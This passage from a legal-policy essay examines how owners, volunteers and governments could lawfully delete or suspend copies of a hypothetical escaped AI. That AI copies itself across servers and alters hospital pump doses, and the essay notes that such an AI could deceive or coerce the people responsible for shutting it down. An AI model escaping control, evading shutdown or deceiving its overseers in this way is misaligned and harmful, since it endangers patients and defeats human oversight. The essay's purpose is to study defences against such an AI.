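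Like Hugging Face in July, the hospital company can defend only its own network. It could, however, ask an American court to order the developer to stop the Oregon copies.

The contractor's position is the least certain, mainly because the memorandum requires a foreign group and nobody directs the AI's copies. The cluster's owner might be committing a crime by knowingly helping the AI break into American hospitals, but one person is not obviously a group. In Ohio, the contractor could work for the university, as any security company could. The contractor might also help the FBI carry out a warrant, if a judge accepted that the AI's break-in was a crime.

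### How the answers change when a server moves

The willing owner would be much easier to deal with in Texas, where the hospital company could sue. The developer could also use the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which in extraordinary circumstances lets a federal court order officers to seize property without warning the other side, to stop a trade secret from spreading. A model's weights would normally qualify, but the court would have to decide whether the owner had misappropriated weights that the AI had copied by itself, which is a new question. The Act also requires the applicant to post security and lets anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure sue.

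If the same owner were in Japan, the police might be able to order the removal of the copy, or remove it themselves, without going to court. Their new power does not require the owner's consent.

If the hijacked university server were in the hostile state, the university might be glad to delete the AI, and anyone could lawfully e-mail the university a warning. But if the university did not know how to find the copy, Ohio's reservists could not help, and the hostile state's government might refuse to let American specialists log in, even with the university's permission.

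### What the lawful operations had in common

Every clearly lawful operation in the earlier cases had permission from an owner, a court or a state. Michigan's volunteers need the owner's consent, the FBI deleted PlugX under a judge's warrant, and Japan's police act under a statute. The IT Army's foreign volunteers had only a Ukrainian minister's invitation, which had no legal force where they lived.

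The permission also described the target closely enough for someone else to check which computers it covered. The FBI could send its command only to American computers that had contacted PlugX's server. Microsoft's court orders identify the domain names it may take over. Permission to act against "any server running the rogue AI" could not be checked in the same way until investigators could reliably recognise a copy.

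The rules agree much less on who pays for mistakes. An American court that grants a company an early injunction normally requires security to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. Estonian law leaves claims by outsiders open, while Michigan law protects both the volunteer and the state from many such claims. A contractor under the August 2026 memorandum may have to post a bond, but nothing requires that money to go to the owner of a wrongly wiped server. An innocent owner can therefore bear the losses from a lawful operation.

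A judge or an official normally checks the plan before anyone acts against a server, but in an emergency Japan's police can act first and inform the oversight commission afterwards. That exception is probably the best existing model for responding to a fast-moving AI, although its value depends on the quality of the later review.

### Necessity, the volunteer's best argument

An uninvited volunteer has no permission from anyone. If prosecutors bring charges, the volunteer's best argument is the defence of necessity for private people, which is that breaking the law averted a greater harm. This defence is legally separate from the similar plea that Japan might make to another government.

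The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, contains a broad version. Its section 3.02, which the encyclopedia entry *Justification* quotes, justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid harm to themselves or someone else, provided that:

- the harm they want to avoid is greater than the harm that the broken law is meant to prevent;
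- no other law provides an exception or defence for that specific situation;
- the legislature has not plainly shown that it wanted to exclude the defence.

On the first condition, Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the judge or jury, rather than the volunteer, decides which harm was the lesser one. Someone who was reckless or negligent in judging the need to act also cannot use the defence against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. A volunteer who misread a log and wiped the wrong server might therefore lose the defence.

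The Code is only a model, and legislatures have changed or ignored it. Hawaii's version, *Choice of evils* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, requires an "imminent" harm, but Pennsylvania's, which PocketLaw reproduces as *Justification generally*, does not use that word. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and that the remaining states restrict it heavily.

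This is a serious problem for the volunteer because the CFAA is a federal law. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not enacted. Lower courts sometimes consider such a defence, but they normally require imminent harm and no legal alternative.

### English law after R v Jones

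An English volunteer might rely on section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967, which lets a person use reasonable force to prevent a crime. The leading case on its limits is the House of Lords' *R v Jones* (2006), about protesters who entered military sites to obstruct the Iraq war. Lord Hoffmann, joined by three other judges on this point, was willing to assume that the facts were as the protesters honestly believed. But he said the court must decide for itself whether the force was reasonable, and must not treat the defendant as "the sheriff in a Western, the only law man in town".

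People who fear a crime must therefore normally call the police. Lord Hoffmann allowed an exception when the danger is imminent and calling for help is impractical, and accepted that acting alone might then even be "praiseworthy". He also quoted an older judgment about a man who pulls down his neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading, though a modern court would say the man should have called the fire brigade.

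*Jones* distinguishes between people who protect themselves and people who act for the public. If the police lack the resources to come, someone under attack may take reasonable steps to defend themselves or their property. But someone who only wants to see the law enforced must go to court or campaign for a change in policy if the authorities refuse to act, because "the law will not tolerate vigilantes". The hospital company would therefore have a better argument than the volunteer. In 2018 English judges again quoted the passage from *Jones* that calls criminal self-help unreasonable (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2018).

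Section 3 is also harder to apply to a rogue AI because it is about preventing crime, which *Jones* held means crime under domestic law. An AI cannot commit a crime, so if no person intended the break-in, there may be no crime to prevent, however many patients are in danger. Lord Hoffmann also doubted whether damaging property counts as "force" under section 3, and deleting a file over the internet seems even further from the ordinary meaning of the word. Another defence, duress of circumstances, can apply without a crime, but only if there is a threat of death or serious injury.

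A later case helps the volunteer. According to LCCSA's *R v Peter Craig Hichens* (2011), a case note from a London solicitors' association, a person can lawfully use force against an innocent third party to prevent a crime, so the university's innocence would not automatically rule out action against its hijacked server. But the courts treat self-help strictly. LCCSA's *R v Paul Burns* (2010) describes the case of a driver who forced a passenger out of his car. The driver might have been entitled to use force as a last resort, once all practicable alternatives had failed, but the court found that he had not reached that point.

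A volunteer who avoids prison could still have to pay damages. The New Law Journal's *Trespass to the person—Battery—Self-defence* (2008) reports a House of Lords ruling that a defendant to a civil claim cannot rely on self-defence if the belief behind it was honest but unreasonable. By the same reasoning, a volunteer who attacked a clean server, sincerely believing it was running the AI, would at least have to show good grounds for that belief.

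### German necessity law

German law is more promising because it has a general necessity defence in statute. Section 34 of the *German Criminal Code* applies when a person cannot otherwise avert a present danger to life, property or another legal interest. The interest they protect must substantially outweigh the one they damage, and the act must be an adequate means of averting the danger. An act that meets these conditions is lawful, not merely excused.

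Section 34 doesn't require anyone to be committing a crime, so it can apply to an AI that nobody directs. Section 32, the Code's rule on self-defence, applies to unlawful attacks, which German lawyers usually understand as human acts.

Section 228 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, allows a person to damage or destroy someone else's thing to ward off a danger that the thing itself poses, if this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. The usual examples are physical, such as a dangerous animal. The section might also cover a server that is attacking a hospital, but the Code defines a thing as a physical object, so a court would have to decide whether deleting a program from the server's disk counts as damaging the server.

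If the volunteer has to go through an innocent third party's machine to reach the AI, section 904 of the Civil Code fits better. It requires an owner to put up with interference that prevents a much greater harm, but entitles the owner to compensation.

A developer could also consider the Civil Code's rules on self-help, which allow a person to seize or damage a thing to secure a legal claim if the authorities cannot help in time. The developer would have to be very sure of its target, because under section 231 someone who wrongly believes these conditions are met must pay damages even if the mistake was not negligent.

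### Public necessity and the San Francisco fire

An old rule in American civil law looks particularly favourable to the volunteer. On 24 December 1849, during a large fire in San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house and shop blown up to stop the flames from spreading. The owners were still carrying out their goods and said they could have saved more. A lower court awarded them $7,500.

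In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court reversed that award. It held that a person who destroys a building in good faith and under apparent necessity, to save the buildings around it, does not have to pay the owner. The court reasoned that otherwise one stubborn owner could "involve a whole city in ruin" by refusing to give way. The owner of the cluster in the hostile state is likewise refusing to give way and putting others at risk.

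Geary was an official, but the court did not limit the rule to officials. Under *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (New Jersey, 1847), a private citizen may destroy a building to stop a fire but is liable if they misjudge the need, whereas a statute can make the judgement of chosen officers conclusive. Courts have also applied the rule to dangers other than fire. In *Newcomb v. Tisdale* (1881), the defendants had cut a levee, flooding someone's crops, and argued that they had to do so to save life and property. The California Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had in effect told the jury to disregard that defence.

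*Surocco* gives only limited support for deleting an AI. The fire reached the site within minutes, so the house would have burned anyway, but the other customers on a shared server would usually have lost nothing if the volunteer had left it alone. The court also required whoever acts to show clearly that the action was necessary. In a later case, the California Supreme Court recognised that the state must sometimes compensate owners when the need to damage their property is less pressing.

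Above all, *Surocco* is about paying damages. A volunteer who won the civil case could still go to prison under the CFAA.

### Where the defence would fail and where it might hold

These laws are worded differently, but a court in any of the three countries would probably look closely at how soon the harm would happen, what else the volunteer could have done and how much damage the act caused.

A copy that is changing the doses on a hospital's infusion pumps poses an imminent danger. One that is only using a rented server's processors probably does not, even if it might do something terrible next month. German courts are somewhat more flexible, since they accept that a continuing danger is "present" if it could turn into harm at any moment. The volunteer would still need evidence about this particular AI, not just a general fear of rogue AI.

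Most volunteers' defence would fail because they had alternatives to breaking in. The developer can switch off the Oregon copies, the cloud company can suspend the Frankfurt account, and the university can unplug its server. The hospital may also be able to disconnect its pumps. A volunteer who broke in without first contacting any of them would have almost no chance of a successful defence. The same is true if officials know about the server and have decided to leave it running, perhaps to trace other copies. Under *Jones*, that is a decision to challenge in court.

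Proportionality depends on what the volunteer does to the server. Pausing one program to protect patients is easier to defend than wiping a disk that might hold years of research. The act must also do some good, and it may do none if other copies of the AI can continue the attack.

The defence might succeed in a case like this. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a security researcher in Berlin sees that the copy in Frankfurt is changing pump doses in a German hospital. The hospital cannot find anyone who knows how to disconnect the pumps. Nobody answers the cloud company's emergency line, and the police promise to call back. The researcher pauses that one program without affecting other customers, keeps the logs and immediately tells the company and the police.

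A German court could well find the researcher's act lawful under section 34. An English court might accept duress of circumstances, although that defence usually covers threats to people the defendant is responsible for, and the patients are strangers. An American federal court might not allow such a defence, but a prosecutor would have good reason not to bring the case. Even in Germany, the defence would cover only that act, not a search for copies on other servers.

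The cluster in the hostile state is a much weaker case. The volunteer could truthfully say that the owner and the government there had refused to help, but that country's courts would be unlikely to accept this as an excuse. A volunteer at home would also have had alternatives, such as giving the address to their own government.

### Errors in a list of targets

A volunteer who correctly identifies one server could still cause great harm by attacking a list of addresses. Suppose an operation disrupts 2,000 addresses, of which 95% are correctly identified. If each of the 100 wrong addresses is a server with 50 customers, the operation affects 5,000 bystanders.

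Taking down the servers that do run the AI may harm even more bystanders. If the AI is one of 50 customers on each of those 1,900 servers, taking them all offline would cut off another 93,100 customers. The cloud companies could avoid nearly all of this harm by stopping only the AI's virtual machines, but an outsider who floods the servers with traffic would disrupt the other customers too.

A list that is 95% right is also hard to produce. Suppose 2,000 copies are hidden among a million servers, and a scan finds 1,900 of them. The list can include only 100 wrong addresses if it is to be 95% right, so the scan must wrongly flag no more than about one clean server in 10,000. If it wrongly flags one in 100, it will add almost 10,000 wrong addresses, and fewer than one in six on the list will be right. Cloud companies also reassign addresses, so one that was right on Friday may belong to a different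 customer on Monday.

Correctly identifying a server that hosts the AI doesn't show what else the server does. It may be a hijacked hospital machine that also handles test results or controls equipment, and disabling it could injure patients. Usually only the hospital knows what depends on the machine, which is another reason to contact the owner before interfering with it.

### Emergency orders to hosts

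One way to close the gap is to let an official order any host to suspend a copy of the AI immediately. Britain has considered a similar power. The Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (published by the campaign group ControlAI as *Alex Sobel's amendment*) would allow regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. Ministers could then order the shutdown of a data centre or the AI systems in it. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that members of the House of Lords were also calling for emergency shutdown powers.

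The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, applies to large companies that sell access to AI. It doesn't cover ordinary hosts, but its appeal procedure could work for them too. A company that receives an order under the bill has to obey it first. It then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary has not decided within five days. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Under a similar law for hosts, a cloud company could act at once without worrying that a customer would sue it for suspending the account.

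The best argument against such orders is that officials could use them too freely. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

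A law on emergency orders would therefore have to define what evidence justifies one. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises recent proposals from California and Congress for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. None of those proposals had become law by 23 November. A better trigger for an order to a host might be two independent confirmations that a copy is on the server, plus evidence that the copy has broken into another system. Without evidence of a break-in, officials could not issue an order, but they could still ask the host to remove the copy.

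An order also has to take effect. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how the decision would be carried out. They warn that a capable AI could deceive or coerce the people responsible, or break into the computer systems used to transmit the order. An order could also be worded in a way that leaves the AI running. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, describes an October order that allows an electricity distributor to move large users to backup power. That helps the grid, but a rogue AI in one of those data centres would keep running.

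### Warrants prepared in advance

Hijacked machines need a different solution, because many of their owners will not read a message in time. Congress could amend the rules on search warrants to expressly cover rogue AI and allow its deletion, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. A judge could then approve a tested method of removing the AI, and investigators could add new addresses to the warrant as they found them. Courts already do something similar for Microsoft when they appoint a monitor to approve further domain seizures.

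The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the place that officers will search, and a warrant for any computer where the AI might turn up looks like the general warrants that the amendment was written to prevent. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed warrants that take effect only when a future event occurs, but there must already be probable cause to believe that the event will occur. No judge could find probable cause for an AI that has not yet escaped.

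The government could do most of the work before an AI escaped, but it could not get the warrant until afterwards. It could write the application, test deletion methods with outside experts and keep a judge on call. The judge could then approve a first list of addresses within hours of the escape and extend it several times a day, though this would not help with servers abroad.

### A standing reserve and limited immunity

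A vetted reserve would supply people to carry out these warrants and help owners who cannot remove the AI themselves. Members could train together, hold security clearances and agree in advance which agency would direct them. An American reserve would need a federal law extending the CFAA's exemption for police work to members on duty, because the reserve would not otherwise give them any new legal authority.

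Its main weakness, like Estonia's, would be that employers would need the best members in a large emergency. The government could recruit more university researchers and recently retired specialists, but they might know less about current cloud systems. It could also pay employers to let a few people be on call at all times.

Limited immunity would go further by protecting people outside government who act on an official request. The protection could be limited to reversible steps, such as pausing a program or blocking its traffic, on servers that an official had identified in writing. Participants would have to keep logs, report within an hour and stop if the owner objected. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. This would be much narrower than a right to hack back, because participants could not choose the target.

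One objection to immunity is that it leaves the owner of a wrongly paused server to bear the loss. The judges in *Surocco* saw the same problem and hoped that the legislature would decide how to compensate people whose houses were destroyed. A public fund could compensate the server owners. If each of the 5,000 bystanders at the wrong addresses lost $1,000, paying them all would cost $5 million. A government facing a rogue AI could afford that, and the prospect of paying would give officials a reason to check the list.

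### Consent in advance

Contracts and advance agreements could close some of the gap without any new law. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, some companies already ask AI suppliers for something like a kill switch in their contracts. Cloud contracts could similarly let the provider pause a customer's machine for a few hours on credible evidence of a rogue AI. A university could sign an agreement with a response team in advance, so that the team could log in at any hour without waiting for permission. Organizations that signed would have to trust the team with broad access to their systems, and an AI that stole the team's credentials could use that access too.

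Neither contracts nor the new powers would make it lawful to enter the cluster in the hostile state. One critic of the American bill told Computer Weekly that no US order can reach people who run open or foreign copies. The United States would have to persuade the hostile state's government to act or, if the danger was great enough, send its own officers and answer for what they did.
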